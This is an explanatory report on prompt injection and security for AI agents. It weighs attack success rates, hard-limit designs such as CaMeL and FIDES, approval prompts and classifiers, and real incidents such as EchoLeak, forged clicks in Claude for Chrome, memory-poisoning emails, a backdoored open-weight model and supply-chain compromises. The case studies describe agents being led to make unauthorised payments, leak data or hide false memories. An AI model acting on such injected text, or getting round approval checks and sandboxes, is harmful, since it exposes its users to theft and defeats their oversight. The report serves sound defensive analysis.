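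The test made the attacker's work easier because the attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions, and those instructions told the assistant to act on its own and send without asking the user. An ordinary user of Duet or dots would expect to be asked first. The harm was also small, usually an unwanted acknowledgement, and a model might be more careful when £1,840 is at stake. The tested models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the experiment is best read as evidence about a type of attack, not as an estimate for current products.

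In tests, agents were less likely to take unauthorised actions when they had clearer information about the user's wishes. In one test without any attacker, an agent that had first handled legitimate requests from a colleague was less likely to accept a request outside what the user had delegated. The rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. In another test, a colleague's message combined an authorised task with a request to send an unauthorised email to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the email in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside messages needed her approval, GPT-5.4 never sent it and GPT-5.2 sent it in 12% of cases.

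Choi and colleagues found a similar limit with their data injections, which often got past defences that stop ordinary injections. Both studies suggest that developers have been training models on the easier part of the problem.

### Is the problem impossible to solve?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose the joinery firm's agent receives an email saying that the timber merchant has changed banks. Updating the record is right if the merchant wrote the email, but leads to a theft if a stranger did. If the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases, it will behave the same way in both.

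Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes the change after seeing that email. It errs with probability *p* in the stranger's world and 1 − *p* in the merchant's world. The two add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that never makes the change is safe from the stranger but fails the merchant every time. More training can change *p*, but lowering one error probability raises the other by the same amount.

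The main text presents the argument informally, and an appendix proves this narrower result. The proof is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can't tell the two worlds apart. The researchers accept that a trusted check would remove the dilemma, and that they haven't shown such a pair of worlds exists in every use of an agent. For example, the joinery firm's owner could phone the merchant on a number she already has. The agent would then see different evidence in the two worlds and could act correctly in both.

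Many of the successful attacks in their own experiment also did not meet this strict condition. The emails contained messages that the user had supposedly written, but her mailbox would have shown that she never sent them. The assistant could send mail but had no tool for looking up old messages, so it couldn't check. Better tools might have stopped some of these attacks without any change to the model.

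The researchers reply that an attacker can invent endless stories, while each kind of check covers only some of them. A story about an important client who is about to leave, for instance, may be impossible to check before the agent has to act. But a firm only needs a check before the few actions that could do serious damage, such as paying a new account, and an attacker can't add to those actions by inventing more stories. The researchers' argument is stronger for a general assistant that can take hundreds of consequential actions, each of which could have many legitimate reasons.

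The two mistakes also have different costs. Suppose wrongly refusing a change costs the owner £10 of her time, while accepting a false one costs her £1,840. Always refusing is then cheaper than always accepting unless fewer than about one in 185 such emails is false. The trade-off remains, but for payments refusing is the obvious choice, and the agent can tell the owner why it refused. For a request to confirm a meeting, always agreeing may be just as sensible.

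The impossibility argument applies when an honest request and a fraud give the model the same evidence, so no amount of training can make it choose correctly both times. Training can help when the evidence differs but the model misses the difference, and the sharp fall in attack success rates during 2026 suggests that many attacks are of this kind.

### Would a more capable model resist better?

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it adds that using such a model is not always feasible or worth the cost. The expectation is plausible because a model doesn't get tired, can compare an email with a thousand earlier ones in seconds, and can train against millions of attacks, far more than any person encounters.

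The evidence on whether more capable models resist attacks better is mixed. When operating a computer with reasoning mode on, Claude Opus 5 was harder to attack than the less capable Sonnet 5, with attacks succeeding 0.18% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.25% against Sonnet 5. But when the stronger Shade attacked the same two models in coding, it succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19% against Sonnet 5. Greater capability alone doesn't make a model resistant, and a model that follows complex instructions well may also follow an attacker's. OpenAI's remark about cost also matters, because products often give part of the work to cheaper or older models, as Fable 5.1 did with Opus 4.8.

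None of these tests measured how people respond to the same attacks. Anthropic's claim that a human contractor would have fallen for its February exercise is a reasonable guess, but nobody gave contractors the same prompt. Without that comparison, an 8.5% rate could be far better or far worse than an office worker's.

A test that could settle the question would use the complete product that customers use, with its safeguards on. Attackers independent of the developer would have weeks to work, a prize large enough to motivate them, and scenarios that the developer had never used in training. They would use false claims and false data as well as commands. The test would include an equal number of true claims that looked just as suspicious, so that an agent couldn't get a perfect score by refusing everything. Office workers would do the same tasks with the same inbox, tools and permissions.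 The testers would then report how the attacks' success rate rises with attackers' spending in each scenario. The results would show that training had worked if the rate stayed low even as spending grew, while the agent still acted on the true claims.

Testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes to show with 95% confidence that an attacker succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts. Gray Swan's competitions have been large enough for that, but every model in them failed far more often than once in 10,000.

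## Do hard limits and approval prompts work in practice?

Some attacks succeed against even the best-trained models, so security depends heavily on two safeguards outside the model, fixed limits in the surrounding software and approval by the user. Fixed limits have stopped nearly every attack in published tests, but they also block legitimate work, and mistakes in building them have left gaps. Approval prompts are easier to build, but users approve so many of them that it is hard to tell how much protection they give.

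### What hard limits cost

Researchers often measure how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks in simulated accounts. Some of the emails, files and web pages it reads contain hostile text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Each run shows whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version with 949 cases.

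| Suite | Users' tasks | Attackers' goals | Cases | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 | Handle email, calendar and files |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Read files, make payments, change account details |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Find and book hotels, restaurants and cars |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send messages, manage channels, read and post web pages |

CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program in advance and checks where every value came from, is the strictest design that researchers have tested widely on AgentDojo. CaMeL's designers reported in the June 2025 version of their paper that an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Many firms would accept that drop for such strong protection.

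Other teams have measured a much larger loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with two models. With CaMeL's policies (the rules on which values may go into each tool) switched off, only the fixed program protected the user, and CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model, and every attack in the finished runs failed. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% is about 11% to 64%. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. They also saw no successful attack, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

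How the tests were run may explain part of the gap. Both teams were presenting their own systems, so they had less reason than CaMeL's designers to tune it. If Ma and Schmid used GPT-4o mini for this test, as they did for their main comparison, the small, older model may have written poor programs. When a policy blocks a payment, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm it, but a benchmark has no user to answer, so the task would probably count as failed.

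### The tasks that limits exclude

Several of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents. The file comes from outside, so a rule that allows only trusted values into a payment blocks the task even when nobody is attacking. The joinery firm's invoices are files of this kind. Another system, TypeGuard, has the same problem. According to Garby and colleagues, it completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks before it enforced similar rules and 8 afterwards. CaMeL completed 7.

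Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, can get around this by marking certain outside values as acceptable when it writes its program, before it reads any outside content. It completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. When the researchers removed this option, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

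In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false request. A rule based on where data comes from can't distinguish the real file from the altered one because both come from the same place, so it can only block both.

The fixed program also causes failures because it can't respond to surprises. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that one agent divides among four others. Over 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better models will write programs that allow for more surprises.

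Most of these failures occurred when an agent learned only from a tool's result that the task needed another step. In some others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program was written in advance, so it carried on with the wrong data. An ordinary agent might have noticed the substitution and tried something else.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen pose a harder problem. An email tool does the same thing every time, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, so the planning model has to anticipate what the screen might show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write long programs that covered many possibilities, such as a cookie notice appearing. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5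 and 4 for AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that went unused in a given run.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The figure covers the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without protection, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 31 of the 109 (28%). This rate is more relevant to the joinery firm, which can't pay an invoice five times and keep the best result.

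Looser limits reduce task completion much less than strict ones. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that writes limits for each task and lets the agent choose its own steps within them. Across the models tested, the system completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent without limits. It often failed because it had to write the limits before seeing the data and guessed its contents wrongly.

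SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid's system, gives the agent a reference number and a short summary instead of private data, and lets only a separate program carry out actions. With GPT-4o mini, the agent completed 59 of 97 tasks, compared with 68 without protection, and the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%. The summaries can still pass some outside text to the planning model, so hostile text may influence what the agent proposes.

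AgentDojo's attacks are fairly simple, so with the newest models it is more useful for measuring how many legitimate tasks these limits block than how many attacks they prevent. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, none of the 949 attack cases succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work.

### Whether products use these designs

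Microsoft has come closest to offering such a design to the public. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, a system it added in May 2026 to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and anything derived from several pieces takes the strictest of their labels. Before a tool runs, ordinary software checks the labels on what the agent has read against the tool's rules. For example, if an agent has read a private file, FIDES stops it from posting a public comment.

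Labels can also list who may read something. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. A reply based on both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore has to ask Alex before it can send Marco the sales figures from Priya's email, whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake caused the attempt.

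GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has added an experimental version to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, but this version covers only some tools. Both features are off by default. Microsoft also admits that FIDES treats a tool as trusted and public if its developer forgets to label it. One untrusted email makes the rest of the run untrusted, so the rules may block harmless actions later.

Google's critic in Chrome borrows some of CaMeL's ideas. OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Duet appear to rely on isolated computers, classifiers and approval prompts, and their models still read outside content while deciding what to do next. As of December 2026, the strictest designs seem to have reached developers as experiments but not to have become standard in mainstream assistants. Nobody has measured what ordinary users would give up if they did.

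At the joinery firm, FIDES would interrupt every invoice run if the payment tool refused to act on untrusted content, because invoices always come from outside. The owner would have to approve the payments each Friday, so a hard limit on a task like this turns into an approval prompt.

### Flaws in the limits themselves

Hard limits can fail because the software that enforces them can have bugs. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the security company Check Point found a way to get private data out of ChatGPT even with Lockdown Mode restricting its outside connections. Check Point warned that attackers might also have used the flaw to steal passwords or install malicious software, in one version without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers in September 2026, and Check Point published its findings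 in November.

The principle behind Lockdown Mode is sound, because data can't leave if every route out is closed. However, OpenAI had left one route open. The repair closed it to every attacker, but nobody can be sure that there are no others.

Coding agents have had similar faults. Help Net Security summarises a 2026 report by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. One flaw it covers was in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, whose own output could change the boundary of its sandbox. OpenAI had broken a basic rule of sandboxing, that the program inside must not be able to change its own limits. Here too, the fault was in the implementation, so the principle of sandboxing still holds.

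The flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, raises more doubt about the principle. Cursor kept a list of commands that the agent could run without asking. An attacker who tampered with the agent's surroundings could make these commands run hostile code, and the list made the attack easier because no prompt appeared. Cursor can fix this fault, but any such list depends on a command's name determining what it will do. A sandbox limits what a command can do, whatever its name.

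Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69% to 98.6% failed, depending on the kind of attack. There are so many ways to do the same thing on a computer that nobody can list every harmful command in advance.

Outside researchers keep finding such flaws in the main products. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for new attacks, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only changed what a model wrote and attacks on modes with permission checks switched off, so a winning entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. OWASP's survey counted 22 published security advisories for Claude Code and 57 for n8n, a tool for automating office work. These counts don't show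 which product is safer, because popular products that report their flaws openly collect more advisories.

### Gaps between agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it fails when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the joinery firm has an inbox agent, a bank agent and a coordinator, each protected by CaMeL. The inbox agent returns the text of a stranger's invoice, and the coordinator's program puts that text into a request to the bank agent. The bank agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model reads the stranger's words as part of a trusted instruction. The stranger has then influenced the plan for the payment, even though every agent followed its own rules.

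They also prove that the problem is general. If a user can ask any agent to use one tool's result in a request to another tool or agent, and some tool returns untrusted data, there will always be a request that carries this data into another agent's instructions. A system of several agents therefore lacks the guarantee even when each agent has it.

The fix is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinator writes a plain instruction, such as "pay the attached bill", and passes the bill through a channel that the bank agent's planning model can't read. The software refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. In tests on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. The separate channels reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points, but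 by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Foerster and colleagues found that deceptive content on a web page could lead their protected agent to an attacker's site without adding any step to its program. The program already contained alternatives for different pages, and the agent chose between them by looking at the screen, so a false screen could make it choose wrongly. The researchers tried two extra checks, but attacks got past both. A fixed program protects the user much better when it has few alternatives, as in the invoice run.

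All these limits also depend on someone writing the right rules. Rashidi notes that every method of enforcement in the 39 papers he reviewed assumes an honest policy author and does not address that person's mistakes. If the joinery firm's software allowed payments to any account in its records, for example, it could enforce that rule perfectly and still pay a stranger whose account number had got into the records.

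### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a user approves 930 and rejects 70. The approval rate would be 93% whether the user approved or rejected the harmful one. A user who rejected 70 requests at random would have a 7% chance of stopping it. To learn how well people check, Anthropic would have to plant harmful requests and count how many users reject.

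Anthropic's usage data from early 2026 also shows that people give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, rather than check each step.

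This can be a sensible way to supervise programming, where a test may reveal a mistake and the programmer can restore an earlier version. It works badly for payments, because the owner may notice a theft only after the money has gone. The data also comes from ordinary use, not an experiment. People who keep using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may have trusted agents more from the start, so experience may not explain their behaviour.

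Two flaws that Rashidi lists show that even a careful user can't rely on a prompt that comes too late. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project before it starts work there. In older versions, one flaw could let the project's code run before the user had answered, and another could send out the user's access keys. Anthropic has fixed both, but they show that even a low-risk task can be dangerous if the agent runs on a machine that holds valuable keys.

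The number of prompts in the joinery firm's invoice run depends on the setting. An ordinary run has twenty tool calls, and the run with the hostile email has twenty-two.

| Setting | Prompts on an ordinary Friday | Prompts with the hostile email | Prompts over 50 ordinary Fridays | Chances to stop the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask always | 20 | 22 | 1,000 | Change of bank details; payment |
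| Ask for payments | 3 | 3 | 150 | Payment |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

If the agent always asked for approval, the owner would have to stay alert through 998 or so routine requests to notice the two that matter. That is a bigger problem than the time involved, since answering all 1,000 prompts at ten seconds each would take her less than three hours a year.

Asking for approval only before payments is less tiring, but it lets the agent make other changes unchecked. By the time the prompt for the timber merchant's £1,840 appears, the agent has already replaced the merchant's account number in the firm's records, so the number in the prompt will match them. The owner would have to look at an old invoice to see the change.

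A better setting would also require her approval before any change to a supplier's bank details. That would add no prompts in an ordinary week and one in the week of the attack. She would probably read such a rare prompt more carefully, and it would appear before the false number replaced the true one.

An approval prompt also has to cover exactly what the agent then does. In SecureClaw, each approval applies to one complete request, including the recipient, and expires. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the separate program that carries out actions rejects the request.

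The illusion of oversight that the Frontier Model Forum warns about could lead firms to neglect other safeguards. A firm that believes a person checks every payment may see no need for a daily limit, which would leave it less safe than a firm that has the limit but no prompts. Microsoft argues that constant approval requests make people less vigilant and remove the independence that makes agents useful. It would prompt the user only when an action breaks a fixed rule, and would name the untrusted source or new reader that triggered the prompt.

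Another approach is to let users undo an agent's actions. Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. It found that users often had to choose between giving an agent full access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The researchers propose a file system that holds an agent's changes for review and can restore an earlier state. Users could then check the result of a whole task once instead of approving each action. This works for files and draft records, but not for sent emails or completed payments.

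### Approval by a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of unwanted actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones. After a block, the agent must find another way or ask the user.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 go beyond the user's wishes. The classifier would block about 8 of those 10, along with about 40 harmless actions. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about 48 requests instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be a real problem. People are more likely to take such prompts seriously, but about two unwanted actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

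If these rates held for office work, a classifier would wrongly block at least one call in about 8% of ordinary invoice runs (1 − 0.996^20). The theft succeeds only if two calls get through, the change of bank details and the payment. If the classifier missed each independently 17% of the time, both would get through in about 3% of attacks (0.17²). If the same false story always got both calls through or neither, the figure would be 17%.

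The real figure could be much higher, because Anthropic's 83% covers coding actions that overstepped the user's wishes. An attacker with a convincing story about a change of bank is a harder test.

### Choosing between the three positions

These results give some support to each position. Anthropic's figures suggest that automatic approval can keep an agent useful with few interruptions, which supports releasing agents with layers of safeguards. But the figures come from the company that sells the product, and they don't measure deliberate fraud. Supporters of limits by design can point to tests in which their designs stopped nearly every attack, and to flaws in real products that a fix could close for everyone. But their designs also reduce the number of tasks agents finish, by anywhere from seven percentage points to more than half of what an ordinary agent would complete.

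Hard limits would restrict a general assistant more than a tool built for one job. The program for paying the joinery firm's invoices is short, and a rule that allows payments only to saved accounts, with a prompt before anyone changes a saved account, would rarely interfere. The case for keeping agents to low-risk work is strongest where no such rule exists, or where users would be the main safeguard and nobody has shown that they read the prompts.

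If the joinery firm's agent paid the invoices as well as preparing them, the owner would save another 15 minutes each Friday, worth £5 if her time is worth £20 an hour. One theft of £1,840 would cancel the gain from 368 Fridays, or about seven years. Letting the agent pay is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.27 percentage points to the risk of theft on each run, and counting the trouble a theft would cause lowers that limit further.

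A randomised trial could test whether any design meets that standard. Bookkeepers would work for several months in realistic copies of a small firm's accounts. One group would use agents with classifiers and approval prompts for payments, a second would use agents with a fixed program and rules about accounts, and a third would use agents that only prepare payments for the person to make. These agents would all run on the same model. A fourth group would work without an agent.

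Independent attackers would send false invoices and revise them to get past each design. These would be mixed with genuine changes of bank details. The researchers would record the work completed, the time each person spent, the money lost and the genuine changes refused. If 10% of people in one group and 5% in another lost money, the trial would need about 435 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

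The results would favour layered safeguards if the first group saved the most time and thefts from it stayed below the break-even rate. They would favour limits by design if the second group lost less money without giving up most of the saved time. If the third group did better than both, the governments' advice would be right for this kind of work, and the owner should keep making the payments herself.

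## How much harm have attackers done through agents?

Tests show what an attacker could make an agent do, but not how often criminals have tried or what they have gained. Public warnings often fail to distinguish between flaws that researchers demonstrated, hostile text that someone left where agents might read it, and data or money that victims lost. Of these, the public record covers flaws most fully and losses least. The number of flaws found in a year doesn't measure the harm done, because hundreds of flaws could lead to no losses while a single unnoticed one could lead to many.

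### Flaws that researchers have shown

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes it as a "zero-click" attack, in which an outsider with no account at the victim's company could steal data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking anything.

Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail and files and adding relevant passages to its context. The attacker's email would sit in the mailbox until one of the user's questions brought it up. Its text would then lead Copilot to put private material from the same context into a web address on the attacker's server. Willison (2025) saw this as another case of the lethal trifecta and an extended version of an attack already found in a dozen products. In the simpler version, the data leaves only when the user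 clicks a link. EchoLeak also got past several layers of safeguards, including a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injected text.

Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. No victims are publicly known. Microsoft says attackers did not access sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. Its statement is some evidence because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, but outsiders can't check it, and a theft of this kind may leave records that look like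 normal use.

Four more findings appeared within about ten days in July 2026. They work in quite different ways, although *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents them as one shared flaw.

| Finding | What an attacker would need | What researchers tested | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome | A rogue extension in the user's browser | The released product | None |
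| Secret changes to an agent's memory | The user's email address | Agents and inboxes set up for the test | None |
| A backdoor in an open-weight model | A user who runs the altered model | The researcher's own copy | None |
| Connectors that change after approval | Control of a connector | Public catalogues, with no attack | None |

**Forged clicks.** The security company Manifold Security found that Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, carried out nine built-in tasks without checking whether a person had clicked to start them. Another extension that could run code on Claude's website could therefore start a task that read the user's Gmail or Calendar. According to TechRadar, the tasks also included changing sales records in Salesforce. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic had limited outside requests to these nine tasks in May, after an earlier flaw, but that forged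 clicks still worked eight versions later.

By default, the user still has to approve the task. Manifold's finding scored 7.7 out of 10 for severity with that setting, and 9.6 if the user had let Claude act without asking. These scores don't measure how likely an attack is. The attack doesn't deceive the model, so training the model to resist hostile text would not help. The fix is an ordinary check in the surrounding software.

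**Secret changes to memory.** In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a whole memory attack, whereas the experiments described earlier measured each step separately. They counted an attack as successful only if a single email made the agent store a false memory, the agent's reply gave the user no sign of it, and the memory changed what the agent did in a later session. They trained a model to write such emails by having it practise on their own agents, since a real attacker would not see how the victim's agent responded.

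The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against the open-source agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Sonnet 4.6. The emails went through a real mail system, which makes the test more realistic than pasting hostile text into a prompt. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed that users neither see the agent's tool calls nor inspect its memory. The attack would be much harder to hide in a product that notified users of every change to its memory. The joinery firm's owner would be most exposed if her agent checked the inbox in the background, because she would see only the messages it sent her.

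**A backdoored model.** Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, retrained one to reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. She needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones. A coding agent that used such a model could damage its user's software without reading a hostile document. The attacker would have to persuade people to use the altered copy, which her experiment didn't test.

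A connector links Claude or ChatGPT to another company's service. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 of them from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 (37%) changed after going live. Slack's went from 14 tools to 32, and 21 connectors that could only read data gained tools for creating, editing or deleting it. The rate in the title is for all the connectors combined. It averages out to one change per connector about every 16 days, though most connectors didn't change at all.

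PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such changes, found no attack, and most of the changes were probably ordinary product development. But a company that reviewed a connector in May may be using a very different one by July, and a malicious change would be hard to spot among so many harmless ones.

Demonstrations continued after July. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Zenity Labs took control of five AI browsers using ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations, according to Notebookcheck. CTech reports that a malicious email led Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive with an attacker. Zenity sells security for agents and had announced $125 million in new funding that week. That commercial interest is a reason to check how typical its test conditions were, but the flaws are still real.

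Vendors don't always act on such reports. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviews flaws found by the researcher Johann Rehberger and notes that vendors had left an "alarming number" unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Criminals could have read about those flaws while they still worked, but a list of flaws doesn't show whether they did.

### Hostile text on the open web

In a study published in April 2026, Google's threat-intelligence teams looked for actual prompt injection attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. They first searched for phrases common in known injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, and many were articles and research papers about prompt injection. To filter these out, the teams used Gemini to assess what each suspicious passage was for and whether it looked out of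 place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

Most of the remaining examples were not attempts at theft. Some were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners asked assistants to add useful context to a summary, and others tried to get assistants to recommend a business over its competitors. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading.

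Google found only a small number of injections that aimed to steal data, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. Several other sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer, which Google thought were unlikely to work. It also saw little use of the stronger methods researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a rate that would roughly triple it in a year if it continued (1.32^4 ≈ 3). But Google published no totals, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, while a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 almost certainly would not be. Google also doesn't make clear whether it adjusted for the size of the archive. The largest monthly copies have about 50% more pages than the smallest, so a raw count could rise by a third with no change in attackers' behaviour.

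The study could also have missed serious attacks. Common Crawl leaves out private email, anything that requires a login and most social media. A search for familiar phrases would also miss a message like the joinery firm's hostile invoice, which contains a plausible lie about a bank account. Criminals who want a particular firm's money have more reason to write to that firm than to publish their text. The low sophistication that Google saw is therefore good evidence about the open web but weak evidence about targeted fraud.

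Security companies see some of this private traffic because they scan customers' mail and websites. Barracuda found the invoice email with the hidden request to change payment details through this kind of monitoring. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection.

Vendors' detection counts are hard to interpret, however. A count rises when the vendor gains customers or widens its definition of an attack, even if attackers do nothing new. It may also include tests by the customers' own security staff. Blocked attempts failed against the customer targeted, and the vendor can't count the attempts its product missed. To show a trend, a vendor would have to publish detections per million messages scanned, using the same rules throughout.

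Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws partly on investigations of real break-ins, describes attackers' "industrial-scale" use of generative models. But a criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails or find software flaws has not attacked anyone's agent, so counting such cases as harm through agents would greatly inflate the total.

### What attackers have taken

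The clearest losses came through software that developers install, known as supply-chain attacks. The agent had a different part in each.

| Case | What the attackers did | The agent's part | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Added code that sent data out of an email tool | It used the tool normally | No published count of victims |
| LiteLLM | Put a backdoor in software for building agents | Agent-building software was the way in | Nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours |
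| Nx packages | Stole developers' credentials | Attackers used AI tools on victims' machines to search | 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines |

The publisher of the postmark-mcp package, mentioned earlier, added data-stealing code to a later version. Help Net Security, summarising OWASP's June 2026 report, describes the package as the first malicious MCP server that researchers caught in real use. The publisher used the agent only to reach users' data and did not need to trick the model with hostile text, so a better-trained model would have made no difference. An ordinary email program with a malicious add-on would have leaked data in the same way. A rule restricting where the tool could send data might have stopped the leak.

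LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an application use models from different companies, and dozens of frameworks for building agents rely on it. In March 2026 attackers uploaded backdoored versions to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. People and automated systems downloaded these versions nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available.

That number is an upper limit on direct installations, not a count of victims. Companies' build systems often download the same package many times a day, and some downloads may have been of older, clean versions. A machine that installed the backdoor may have held nothing worth stealing. But a single compromised server could have exposed many customers, so the number of people affected could exceed the number of installations. To measure the real loss, investigators would have to establish which machines ran the code and which credentials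 the attackers later used.

The role of a bot called hackerbot-claw remains unclear. According to one passage of Help Net Security's summary, the backdoored package contained the bot, so anyone who installed an update during those three hours also installed it. According to another, the bot was the attacker and had exploited badly configured automation on GitHub in February, then stolen LiteLLM's publishing token through a compromised set-up at Aqua Security and published two backdoored versions. Both accounts could be true if the bot published copies of itself, but the summary gives no evidence of that.

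If the bot ran the attack without human direction after its launch, as the summary also claims, then the criminals used an AI agent to carry out the attack. If the bot was only part of the package, people may have carried out the theft by ordinary methods. Neither account involves anyone deceiving a victim's agent. Records of who used the stolen token, together with the code of the two packages, should show which account is correct.

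The Nx attack, which Ganesan's comparison included, is the best evidence here of real loss caused through agents. But the attackers' malware was already running on the victims' machines, and an ordinary search program might have found many of the same keys. The count also covers only stolen credentials, not what the thieves did with them.

None of these cases resembles the joinery firm's theft, in which a stranger's message makes an agent spend its user's money. That attack works in tests, but the public record covered here contains no confirmed loss from it.

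### Why advisories cluster in coding agents

OWASP's 2025 report mostly listed plausible threats, but its 2026 report lists published flaws, vendor advisories and breaches in nearly every category of agent risk. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of the main risks for agents. Help Net Security reports that 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks are coding agents.

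After n8n and Claude Code, the projects with the most security advisories are AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). All five are coding agents or semi-autonomous frameworks. Their high counts partly reflect real exposure, since coding agents run commands on machines that hold valuable keys. They also reflect the fact that the users are programmers, who can often read the code and know how to report a fault.

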